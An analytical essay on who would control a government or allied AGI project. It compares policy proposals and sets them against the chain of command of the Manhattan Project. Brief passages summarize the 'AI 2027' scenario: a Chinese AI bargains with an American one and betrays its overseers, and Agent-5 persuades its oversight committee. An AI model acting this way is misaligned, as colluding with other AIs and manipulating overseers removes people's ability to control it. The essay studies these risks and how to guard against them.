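In "AI 2027", China centralizes its AI research earlier and more fully than the United States does. In mid-2026 the Communist Party's general secretary commits the country to catching up and begins to nationalize AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and share their methods, data and computers. The state builds a secure zone for them at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80 percent of new AI chips there.

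On paper, this arrangement leaves hardly any doubt that the general secretary is in charge, but his authority is useless once DeepCent's AI stops treating it as binding. That AI is misaligned too, and in the slowdown ending it bargains with the American system and betrays the party that built it.

Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that if the Chinese AI did obey, it would obey Xi Jinping personally, whatever the party claimed. An automated economy would supply his revenue, so he might not need the population or even the Politburo. Harris and Harris expect that senior officials who realized this might attempt a coup. The only feature of China their reasoning depends on is the absence of other checks. They apply a milder version to the United States, writing that a four-year political appointee who happened to oversee the project might end up with more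 power than any leader in history.

### Secrecy as a cause of concentrated power

OpenBrain's committee exists only because someone leaked a memo. Kokotajlo discussed this kind of secrecy more generally in an essay the same month, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that, by default, the leading company would keep its best systems to itself while they sped up its research, and that only a small circle in the company and the executive branch would know how advanced they were.

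Kokotajlo thinks this is dangerous for two reasons. A few overworked people would have to judge whether the AI was aligned, without help from the many outside experts who might spot their mistakes. The same few people would also choose the goals and loyalties of an extremely powerful system. Congress, the courts, rival companies and the public could not object to these decisions because they would not know about them.

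The idea of a tiny inner circle also appears outside his fiction. Harris and Harris quote a researcher at a frontier lab who thought that, as AI agents took over the work, the "silo" might at some point be one person, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The unnamed source was speculating, but the idea follows fairly directly from automating research under tight security.

National projects make this problem worse if secrecy is the reason for having them. Harris and Harris accept that information about the project's main decisions would have to stay within a small group, to prevent damaging leaks. Theft of the weights or training methods could hand a rival the model, but the government should be glad to announce that its AI refuses orders to rig an election. A project could therefore keep its weights and methods secret while publishing what its systems can do and whom they obey. Governments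 in a hurry tend to classify all of this together, and Kokotajlo's objection is strongest against projects that do.

### The commission's recommendation to Congress

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, put its "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its recommendations of November 2024. It also recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and have the secretary of defense assign AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American manufacturers must fill first.

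Those steps cover money and supplies in some detail. The executive branch would choose the companies, and the Pentagon would give them priority for supplies. The commission did not say who would decide when to stop a training run, whom the AI would obey, or who could inspect it. A recommendation of about a paragraph may be too short to address those questions, but it came from a body that exists to advise Congress, and it gave Congress little to do after approving the money. Multiyear contracts would also weaken the usual annual check, since lawmakers who objected in the second year would already have authorized the third.

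### "America's Superintelligence Project": the right questions, mostly open

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, from special forces operators to constitutional lawyers. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, is mostly about spies, saboteurs and data centers, but its chapter "The chain of command" starts from the view that a project could succeed at everything else and still fail if the people in control misused their power.

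Harris and Harris would put the Department of Energy in charge of supervision because it knows about supercomputers, secure sites and nonproliferation. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI research day to day, so the labs would do that work in a public-private partnership. The department would supervise at a high level and monitor security, the control of the AI systems, and the integrity of the chain of command.

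This would give someone outside the labs a reason to watch their executives, but it would be a weaker check on the president. The president can fire the energy secretary, so although the department could report that a lab director was acting improperly, it would be in a poor position to report the same about the president.

Some of their suggestions are specific. Overseers should talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers, because labs now use their policy staff to filter what the government hears. Researchers should have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. If an AI becomes persuasive enough, nobody should be allowed to question it alone, since it might talk its operator into something. (OpenBrain's committee in the race ending would have needed a stronger rule than this, because Agent-5 persuades all its members.)

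Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as their model. In some circumstances, they report, commanders have held delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons so that they could respond in time, although many people believe that only the president can ever do so. An AI project would similarly have to decide which choices operators may make on the spot and which must go up to someone with more democratic accountability.

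Harris and Harris also recognize a limit to the comparison with nuclear weapons. The operator of a nuclear weapon faces roughly two questions, where to aim and whether to launch, and a code can authorize the answer. The user of an AI system can ask for almost anything. Harris and Harris think someone should validate the instructions given to the most dangerous models, but they don't know how. This would be difficult because a validator would have to judge what an instruction will lead to as well as who sent it, and a plan to take over a ministry can consist of a thousand requests that each look like office work.

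On the remaining points, Harris and Harris ask how many people should sign off on a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how to remove participants who seem compromised without creating a removal process that someone could corrupt. These are probably the right questions, and most proposals don't ask them. But Harris and Harris also insist that the checks must exist before anyone needs them, and that the country might have to break ground on a data center within months. If both are true, construction would start before anyone had answered these questions.

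Two of their other recommendations would make the answers harder to enforce. They want Congress to provide "no-year" money, which the project could keep from one year to the next, and they acknowledge that this kind of funding gives up some of Congress's power over the budget. They also want the project to carry out offensive operations against adversaries from the first day. The project would then both build the AI and use it, two jobs that the nuclear system keeps separate.

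### An allied partnership

If one country's officials are hard to restrain, officials from other countries might help restrain them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States, with members such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The members would pool money to buy the newest chips and build a training cluster on American soil, starting with a pilot project. If the pilot went well, they would enlarge it with each generation of chips. Eventually the partnership might have first or exclusive claim on the best chips, leaving private developers to join it or build smaller models.

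Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five of them, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project comes first on security but last on being non-adversarial, on peacefulness and on resistance to misuse. By misuse he means especially a government using AI to concentrate power or erode democracy. He ranks private companies above a national project on this property, the opposite of Aschenbrenner's conclusion. The rankings are his own judgments, supported by short arguments, and he does not expect them to settle the debate.

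He argues that misuse would be less likely because the project would include "several decision-makers". A single leader can take a very risky decision on little evidence and have subordinates carry it out. When allies and companies are involved, somebody has to produce, share and discuss evidence, and a plan is harder to keep secret.

A few pages later, Belfield suggests that most of the decision-makers would probably only advise. He considers requiring consensus, giving each country one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. He finds that all three risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, and concludes that the US government would more likely decide by itself after notifying or consulting the others. The allies could complain or leave, which he calls "voice" and "exit", terms he takes from the economist Albert Hirschman.

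How much this restrains Washington depends on what the project would lose if an ally left. At first it could lose a lot, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. A partnership that needs new hardware every year or two has to keep its suppliers reasonably content. Belfield's step-by-step design adds to this leverage, since each new cluster gives the members another chance to refuse. But an ally that leaves cannot take back the weights, which are in the United States under American guard. Several of these countries also rely on the American military for their defense, as Belfield notes when he doubts that they could build a rival project.

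The allies' leverage also depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI improves mainly through larger clusters, their threat to leave stays real for years. In a fast intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own software on chips the project already had, and the decisive months could pass before a withheld shipment made any difference. The allies' leverage would then be weakest when American officials had the most power to abuse. Consultation might still help, since foreign governments would at least know that something was going on, which Congress did not learn from OpenBrain.

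### An international project with votes

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* aims to give the other countries actual votes. It is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, whose members voted according to their investment. Nine founding members would start the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. Its author calls the proposal a work in progress that is probably wrong in its details, and has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it. But its draft treaty makes it possible to work out who would win a vote.

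Part of the case for a coalition is statistical. Forethought reasons that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. If each leader in a hypothetical coalition of nine independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, a single national project would face a 10 percent risk, while the chance that at least five of the nine wanted it would be about 0.1 percent. Real leaders are not independent, since the same political movements rise in several countries at once, but a coalition should still lower the risk.

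However, the median leader would not decide most questions. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the same share of the votes, and ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority. The United States could therefore decide all of these alone, so the risk on them would be the same as if one country controlled the project.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and setting limits on the AI's "constitution", the document that tells it how to behave. The United States has 52 percent of the votes, so it would need about 15 points more. The other eight founders together hold 15.

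The United States might not need even those at first. The draft treaty reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing and offers the last 23 percent for sale in stages, partly to companies, whose shares carry no votes. With 52 percent of the equity, the United States has at least two-thirds of the vote whenever no more than 78 percent of the equity carries votes. Before any of the 23 percent is sold, at most 77 percent does. On this reading, the United States could pass every major decision alone until other governments bought in, and for longer if companies bought most of the shares.

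The note's summary guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so Washington would need five partners. The draft treaty's voting rules omit this requirement. The omission looks like a drafting error, but the requirement determines whether the project is international or American with foreign investors.

Forethought's proposal deals with whom the AI should obey much better than the others do. It is the only one that makes the AI's loyalties a formal decision and specifies which body makes it. The members would set limits on the AI's constitution by a two-thirds vote, and those limits should prevent loyalty to any single person or country.

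The plan also includes physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the founding members' leaders would all have access to kill switches for the data centers. The note concedes that Washington might refuse this and offers a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders by a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can recover it but any fewer reveal nothing about it.

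Split keys protect a stored model from a member that wants to steal it. They offer less protection once the model is running, because a data center normally has to decrypt the weights to run them. A kill switch works on a running model, but it can only stop a project, and a government might hesitate to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment over a suspicion.

Forethought's draft treaty also has a gap that AI companies have now. Its list of major decisions includes deploying a model, but not starting a training run or using a new model inside the project. By default, a simple majority would decide those two, and the United States would have that majority with 52 percent of the vote. The draft doesn't say which American official would cast that vote.

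### Public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist writing from the left, focuses first on who should lose control. In an October 2026 column, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few "oligarchs" should not own. Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. Three days after the column, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty that "the people must win", and names the Defense Production Act as the means of doing it.

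The act gives its powers to the president. Whatever the public's claim to the companies, the first orders under Ackerman's plan would come from the White House, and the staff most used to applying the act are in the Defense Department. This fits awkwardly with Ackerman's complaint that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. He might answer that the public can vote out a president but not Altman. That is a real difference, though it only helps if the next election comes in time and is fair. The act may also be too weak for his plan, since it covers orders to companies rather than ownership of them, and Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition to any expropriation.

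Public ownership could put other people in charge. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nationalizing the two companies only if investors give up on them. Public laboratories would then take over the research under congressional oversight, and the data centers would become something like water or electricity utilities, strictly regulated and locally or regionally owned.

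That division is more relevant to control than the change of ownership. The people who train a model would have to ask somebody else for the computers to run it on, so a laboratory director with bad intentions would need accomplices in several regional utilities. But the division suits a modest kind of AI. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful goal and want the public laboratories to drop it, and they worry more about advertisers than about coups. A government that believed it was racing China to superintelligence would be unlikely to leave the computers with regional utilities. The laboratories would also be federal agencies, and presidents usually appoint the heads of federal agencies, so Congress would have to pass a law to make the laboratories independent.

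Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would keep the companies but give the government voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions, according to *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason.

### The case against government control

In a June 2026 piece for the R Street Institute opposing all such plans, Adam Thierer argues that regulators, bureaucrats and "politically connected players" would give the orders. He says companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians, while officials would decide which firms, designs and uses of AI deserved support.

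His best evidence comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only remedy was to abolish it. Officials supervising a single AGI project would depend on their contractor even more, because they would have no other company to turn to. Kahn's observation therefore counts against the loose partnerships that Harris and Harris and Belfield favor at least as much as against outright state ownership.

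Thierer also fears for free speech. If officials can pressure the companies, what a model will discuss becomes a political decision. He points to the Federal Communications Commission, whose chairman has threatened broadcasters' licenses over coverage he disliked. An AI project would give officials much finer control than licensing does, because a developer can adjust what a model tells everyone who uses it.

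Thierer relies on competition to keep AI companies in check, and he does not discuss the power of their executives. Competition works well against a product that customers dislike, because they can leave a chatbot that lectures them or slants the news. It does little about a system that customers never see, and in "AI 2027" the dangerous models work inside OpenBrain for months before anyone outside can buy anything like them. Rivals might restrain such a company if they were close behind, because no chief executive would then have an overwhelming lead. Thierer assumes that rivals will stay that close. If they don't, his position leaves all five decisions to whoever runs the leading company.

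Ackerman and Thierer are therefore each persuasive about the people they distrust. But Ackerman has little reason to think a president with the Defense Production Act would be gentler than the owners. Thierer gives no reason to expect gentler treatment from owners than from a president if the owners' company were far ahead of its rivals. The table leaves both out and compares the texts that describe how an organization would run. "Silent" means the text gives no answer.

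| Text | Training | Use | Obedience | Inspection | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" | Company leaders, then a joint committee | The committee | A vague company document that points to company leaders | A leak to the press, then the committee's government members | White House fails to replace the chief executive; silent on the committee |
| US-China commission | Executive branch picks and funds companies; silent on who decides to stop | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
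| Harris and Harris | Labs, under the Energy Department | National security officials; sign-off rules left open | Elected civilians in principle; method left open | Overseers with direct access to researchers | Asked, left open |
| Belfield | US government, after consulting allies and companies | The same, with first access for the US | Silent | Possibly a new international agency | Silent on leaders; allies and companies may leave |
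| Forethought's draft treaty | The US, by simple majority | Two-thirds vote for deployment; silent on use inside the project | Two-thirds vote; no loyalty to one person or country | Requires testing; silent on who inspects | Two-thirds vote picks the company; silent on individuals |
| Schneier and Sanders | Public laboratories | Laboratories and regional utilities | "Democratic values"; silent on who interprets them | Congress | Silent |

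## Who controlled the Manhattan Project?

Writers who leave those questions open often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, as a precedent. Short accounts of the project usually overstate the authority of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, saying that he and General Leslie Groves built the bomb in a desert laboratory. They also usually say that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about it, but Henry Wallace, who was vice president until January 1945, did know.

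### Roosevelt's policy group

On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, told President Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether they were right and what a bomb would cost, but to come back to him before starting production. From then on, a Top Policy Group of five was mainly responsible for broad policy: Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall (the Army's chief of staff), Bush, and Bush's deputy, the chemist James Conant.

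Even this small group did not always meet in full. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, only Wallace, Stimson and Bush attended the meeting of December 16, 1941. Roosevelt kept foreign relations for himself and wrote very little down. He answered Bush's November 1941 report about two months later with a handwritten note that said OK and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

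In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the bomb exists in large part because all information on the subject went from Bush to Roosevelt, who approved an enormous program apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein finds it easy to imagine that a more bureaucratic process involving more people would have delayed or prevented the project. German army officials reviewed the same question in early 1942 and decided against a large effort because they thought it would cost too much and take too long to affect the war. This history may suggest that a small circle would help an AGI project move fast, but the same lack of consultation would have let Roosevelt start a bad project just as easily.

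### The general and his supervisors

In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over most of the work, and that September it chose Leslie Groves, an engineer who had recently overseen construction of the Pentagon, to lead the project. Vannevar Bush had doubts about him. According to a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Groves turned up unannounced and said he was in charge, and Bush then sought reassurance from several senior officials.

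Bush got a Military Policy Committee set up to supervise General Groves. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were Rear Admiral William Purnell for the Navy and Major General Wilhelm Styer for the Army. Stimson had wanted seven or nine members, but Groves objected that he could keep three people properly informed but not nine, and he won.

Groves also wrote much of what his superiors read. According to the Military Policy Committee (1942) minutes for November, he would draft the next memorandum to the president, which the members would then discuss. The resulting report, *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), went to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. It asked the president to decide how much to share with the British and what position to take on the bomb after the war. On December 28 Roosevelt approved the program, which eventually cost more than $2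 billion. The Department of Energy notes that the report itemized only about a quarter of that.

Roosevelt had now settled the scale of the project, and Groves made most of the remaining decisions. According to the Department of Energy, within two days of his appointment he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority for materials. He dealt with industrial contractors such as DuPont and Union Carbide, and he had his own intelligence service at home and abroad. Wellerstein calls the project virtually a separate government agency. At its peak it directly employed more than 125,000 people.

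Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security. Under this rule, people learned only what their own jobs required. It also gave Groves power, because very few people knew enough to contradict him about the project as a whole. Staff in one part of the project could not share what they knew with staff in another, and the officials above Groves depended heavily on his reports.

General Groves's authority had limits. In October 1942 he drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the chain reaction, as an enemy alien. The letter needed the signature of Henry Stimson, the civilian secretary of war, who refused to sign it.

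### Oppenheimer's share

By the end of the war, about 2,500 people worked under Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, but the laboratory accounted for about 4 percent of the project's cost. Most of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, where industrial companies ran the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) says that, from General Groves's perspective, the scientists' contributions were crucial but were one component among many.

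Oppenheimer had considerable freedom inside his laboratory. When his staff discovered in 1944 that plutonium would not work in the simplest bomb design, he reorganized the laboratory around a harder one. But he owed his position to Groves, who had chosen him and in 1943 ordered security officers to clear him despite their worries about his communist associations. Oppenheimer could influence how the government used the bomb only by giving advice.

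Los Alamos could not produce its own fuel, so Oppenheimer, its director, could never have built a private bomb. The chief executive of a frontier AI lab usually controls the computers as well as the researchers, so comparing them to Oppenheimer greatly understates their power.

### What the vice president and Congress knew

Bush briefed Vice President Wallace on uranium research in July 1941, before the project had a name, and Wallace then sat on the Top Policy Group. The claim that the vice president did not know about the project applies to his successor, Harry Truman, who became vice president in January 1945. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, a study for a Defense Department agency, repeats the claim without mentioning Wallace.

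Wallace's place was never secure. In the August 1943 minutes, Groves (1943) recorded that the next report to the president would go through Marshall and Stimson and, "if he is available," the vice president. Roosevelt had chosen Wallace personally and had not reserved the seat for vice presidents, so excluding Wallace's successor, Truman, required no rule change.

Truman had come close to the secret earlier, as a senator investigating waste in war production. In June 1943 Stimson telephoned to say that a plant Truman's committee was asking about, near Pasco in Washington state, belonged to a very important secret project. Truman said he needed to hear no more. He heard a rumor that the plant had something to do with a tremendous explosive, but he received no proper briefing until April 25, 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of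 War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) had set out the basic facts two days before, including an estimate that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test was less than three months away, and Truman had to take command of a weapon whose supervisors had had years to form their plans.

Congress funded the Manhattan Project, but few of its members knew about it. At first the War Department paid for the project with money that Congress had already approved for other purposes. By 1944 it needed new funds, so in February Stimson, Marshall and Bush explained the bomb to House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. Four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, received a briefing later. That matches Pry's count of seven legislators who knew, but Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview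 with the congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the number at eight.

The department hid its requests under two dull headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production." According to Groves's later account, Rayburn learned in advance where the money would appear in the bill and told McCormack and Martin. The three then told a few Appropriations Committee members that they had looked into those items and that nobody should question them.

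In early 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project, which had 120,000 workers (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). He had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and had then declined to answer several of its questions. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know what the project was. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being." That May the War Department let Engel and four other congressmen tour Oak Ridge.

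Pry concludes that Congress played an indispensable part, and he is right about the money. But congressional leaders used their standing to stop their colleagues from asking the questions that oversight requires. Their consent made the project lawful enough to continue without giving anyone outside the executive branch a way to judge it. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) traces later secret programs' hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress back to this arrangement.

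The secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, which had several well-placed spies in the project.

### The Interim Committee and the dissenting scientists

In May 1945 Stimson set up an Interim Committee to consider how to handle atomic energy until Congress could create something permanent. The Nuclear Museum lists eight members, including Stimson as chair. The others included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, officials from the Navy and State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became secretary of state. Nobody from Congress belonged to the committee. Groves was not a member either, but the notes of the Interim Committee (1945) show that he attended by invitation.

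Stimson's committee had a scientific panel that gave advice but had no vote. Its four members were Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, all leading figures in the project. The Nuclear Museum says the committee created the panel partly to appease scientists who were uneasy about using the bomb. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

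Much of the unease came from Arthur Compton's own laboratory in Chicago. Szilard tried to reach Truman in May, but the White House sent him to Byrnes, who was unsympathetic. Eugene Rabinowitch then drafted *The Franck Report* (1945) for a committee under the physicist James Franck. It argued that a surprise attack on a city would set off an arms race, and that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place.

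Franck took the report to Washington in June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, so he had to leave it with an assistant. Compton attached a note criticizing the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. On June 16, the Science Panel (1945) reported that it could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and the Interim Committee agreed on June 21, according to the Department of Energy. Army censors later inked out some sentences in Franck's report.

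Szilard's next attempt was a petition to the president, dated July 17, with 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral questions even then. Szilard agreed to send it through official channels. It went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until August 1, when Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference. Truman almost certainly never saw it.

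An honest hearing might not have changed the decision. Some of the strongest supporters of using the bomb were scientists, and Oppenheimer hoped that a horrifying first use would persuade the world to accept international control. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had a seat on the committee and wrote in late June that Japan should have a few days' warning, but his memorandum had no more effect than the petition. Still, Wellerstein finds a clear pattern in which influential scientists argued for what the military and political authorities already found acceptable, while those authorities deliberately blocked people who argued for something else.

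The Chicago scientists also had little to bargain with. They had done their most important work by 1944, and by the summer of 1945 the project needed Hanford's operators and the Los Alamos staff far more than it needed the Chicago group. At Los Alamos, where a refusal to work might have mattered, people were too busy for long discussions, and Oppenheimer discouraged talk about how the government should use the bomb.

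Many of the scientists had also joined to beat Germany. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium and who served on Franck's committee, told Makhijani in an interview that until the spring of 1945 the scientists expected Germany to be the target. The Military Policy Committee had already discussed the Japanese fleet as a target in May 1943. The project's purpose changed while most of its staff kept doing the same work, and no one was obliged to tell them.

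### Who ordered the bombings

Groves drafted the order. Stimson and Marshall approved it from Potsdam, and on July 25 General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it. Under the order, the air force was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities after about August 3, and to drop more "as soon as made ready by the project staff." The same order therefore covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any later attack. Commanders on the Pacific island of Tinian chose the date of the Nagasaki raid, and moved it forward to August 9 because of the weather.

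Truman knew about the plan and approved of it, but he signed no order to bomb. Popular histories sometimes quote a handwritten note of July 31 as the order, but in it he was approving the release of a press statement. Groves later wrote that Truman's decision was one of noninterference, a choice not to upset existing plans. That is a fair description of the process, since the attack would go ahead unless somebody intervened, though it may understate the role of a president who could easily have stopped it.

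A civilian superior could overrule Groves on a specific question if he knew about it and cared, as Stimson had done once. Groves, who chaired the group that selected targets, wanted to bomb Kyoto. Stimson took the city off the list, and when Groves's side raised it again in July, Stimson refused again with Truman's support.

On August 10 Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman at once ordered that nobody use it without his express authority. Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman had told the cabinet he could not bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people. The president's exclusive control over nuclear weapons began with this order, four days after Hiroshima, and none of the committees had designed it. Truman could assert it easily because the third bomb was not yet usable, and because it would need a ship or aircraft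 to carry it to Tinian and a crew to drop it.

### Civilian control after the war

Kenneth Royall and William Marbury drafted a bill on atomic energy for the War Department. Both lawyers appear in the Interim Committee's notes for July 19, 1945, when almost no one in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October. It would have given control of atomic energy to nine part-time commissioners, whom the president could not easily dismiss, and allowed serving military officers to hold key posts. May's committee initially held only one day of hearings.

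Veterans of the project organized to defeat it. They lobbied Congress and gave lectures, and a good many of them moved to Washington for the purpose. Truman, who had at first supported the bill, backed away, partly because he disliked a commission that the president could hardly remove. Senator Brien McMahon then wrote a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The table compares its terms with wartime practice on four of the five control decisions. (Obedience has no row because it has no nuclear equivalent.)

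| Decision | Wartime practice | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Roosevelt approved the program; Groves and a small committee ran it | Five civilian commissioners, who needed the president's consent every year to make bombs |
| Use | A standing order from the War Department; from August 10, 1945, the president alone | Only the president could release weapons to the armed forces |
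| Inspection | A few congressional leaders, in confidence | A joint committee of Congress with a right to be "fully and currently informed" |
| Removal | The president or secretary of war could dismiss Groves | The Senate confirmed commissioners; the president could dismiss them only for specified faults |

Groves stayed in charge until the new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, and his influence reached well beyond production. In October 1945, Byrnes told his colleagues that he agreed most closely with Groves and that it was too early to discuss international cooperation on atomic energy, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945).

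The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control from the military to civilians but did not spread it very widely. The Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it, and amendments to the bill restored much of the secrecy and a formal role for the military. Wellerstein thinks the final text undermined many of the scientists' aims. Civilian custody of the weapons did not last long. Truman refused a military request for the bombs in 1948, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the Air Force nine of them. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

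The reform is still the most hopeful part of the history, because Congress took a secret project away from the people who ran it. Congress could do this because Hiroshima had ended the secrecy, the war was over, and the scientists could speak in public. Groves could lobby against the change, but he could not use the bombs to resist it.

### How long did Britain's veto last?

The mutual-consent clause of the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a nominal say from August 1943. Britain was ahead in some of the science at the start of the decade but could not afford a full program during the war. It accepted American leadership reluctantly, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history (Gosling, 2010).

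The British gave their consent once, in early July 1945, when Churchill approved the use of the bomb without asking for a discussion. His representative recorded the approval on July 4 at a meeting in Washington. Two weeks earlier, the Interim Committee had recommended removing the clause that required British consent. No evidence suggests that a British refusal would have stopped the attack, and Churchill did not want to test this.

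The clause had little support after the war. Senior senators learned of the agreement only in 1947, after the act of 1946 had cut Britain off from American nuclear information, and were appalled that a foreign government had a veto over the use of American nuclear weapons. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in exchange for limited technical cooperation, at a time when it badly needed American economic aid.

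The veto lasted about four and a half years on paper, and nobody used it to refuse anything. It was weakest in 1945, when it might have mattered, because the finished bombs were American and under American guard. An ally in an AGI project would want its veto written into a treaty or statute that legislators had seen. Even then, Belfield's chip-supplying allies could lose leverage, as Britain did when its contribution became less essential with every month that Hanford and Oak Ridge ran.

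### Where the comparison fails

Because turnover was high, roughly half a million Americans worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, nearly 1 percent of the wartime civilian labor force. If Groves had decided in 1945 to keep the bomb for himself, he would still have needed operators at Oak Ridge, plutonium from Hanford, physicists to assemble the parts and an air force crew willing to fly. He never seems to have wanted to, but needing so many people made it close to impossible. Their cooperation was a check on his power that required no written rule, because the bomb could not do their jobs. An AGI project that automated its own staff would lose this check.

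Truman's order of August 10 would also be hard to copy for an AI system. Bombs became available one at a time, each use was an event that a president could permit or forbid, and a bomb in storage did nothing. There is no single moment at which an AI system is used, so a president would have to decide in advance which of its tasks needed permission.

The Manhattan Project is least useful as a guide to taking over an existing industry, because there was no atomic industry to take over. Wellerstein describes the government creating one from nothing, and the contractors had no atomic business to protect. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and left in 1946. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have investors and hundreds of millions of users, and when their executives negotiated with the government, the companies would already be running the AI systems the government wanted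 in data centers they controlled or rented.

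## What powers does a US president have over AI companies, and how far have they been used?

No American law lets a president take over a company simply because its technology has become important. Presidents have narrower powers, most of which Congress wrote with factories and weapons in mind. In 2026 the Trump administration used, or threatened to use, several of them on AI companies. The most abrupt intervention seems to have relied on export controls, which are usually meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals.

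### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers over private business. Officials can put a priority rating on a contract, which obliges the company to take the order and fill it before its other work. They can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets how much. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president may use these powers when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. To control supplies in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without badly disrupting that market.

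Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down a priority-rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Someone who willfully disobeys the rules faces a fine of at most $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier lab, but the prison term might deter its managers.

The allocation power would matter more to a national project, because the government could use it to send most new AI chips to one developer. Federal officials used it in 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, but no president has yet used it on AI chips or data centers.

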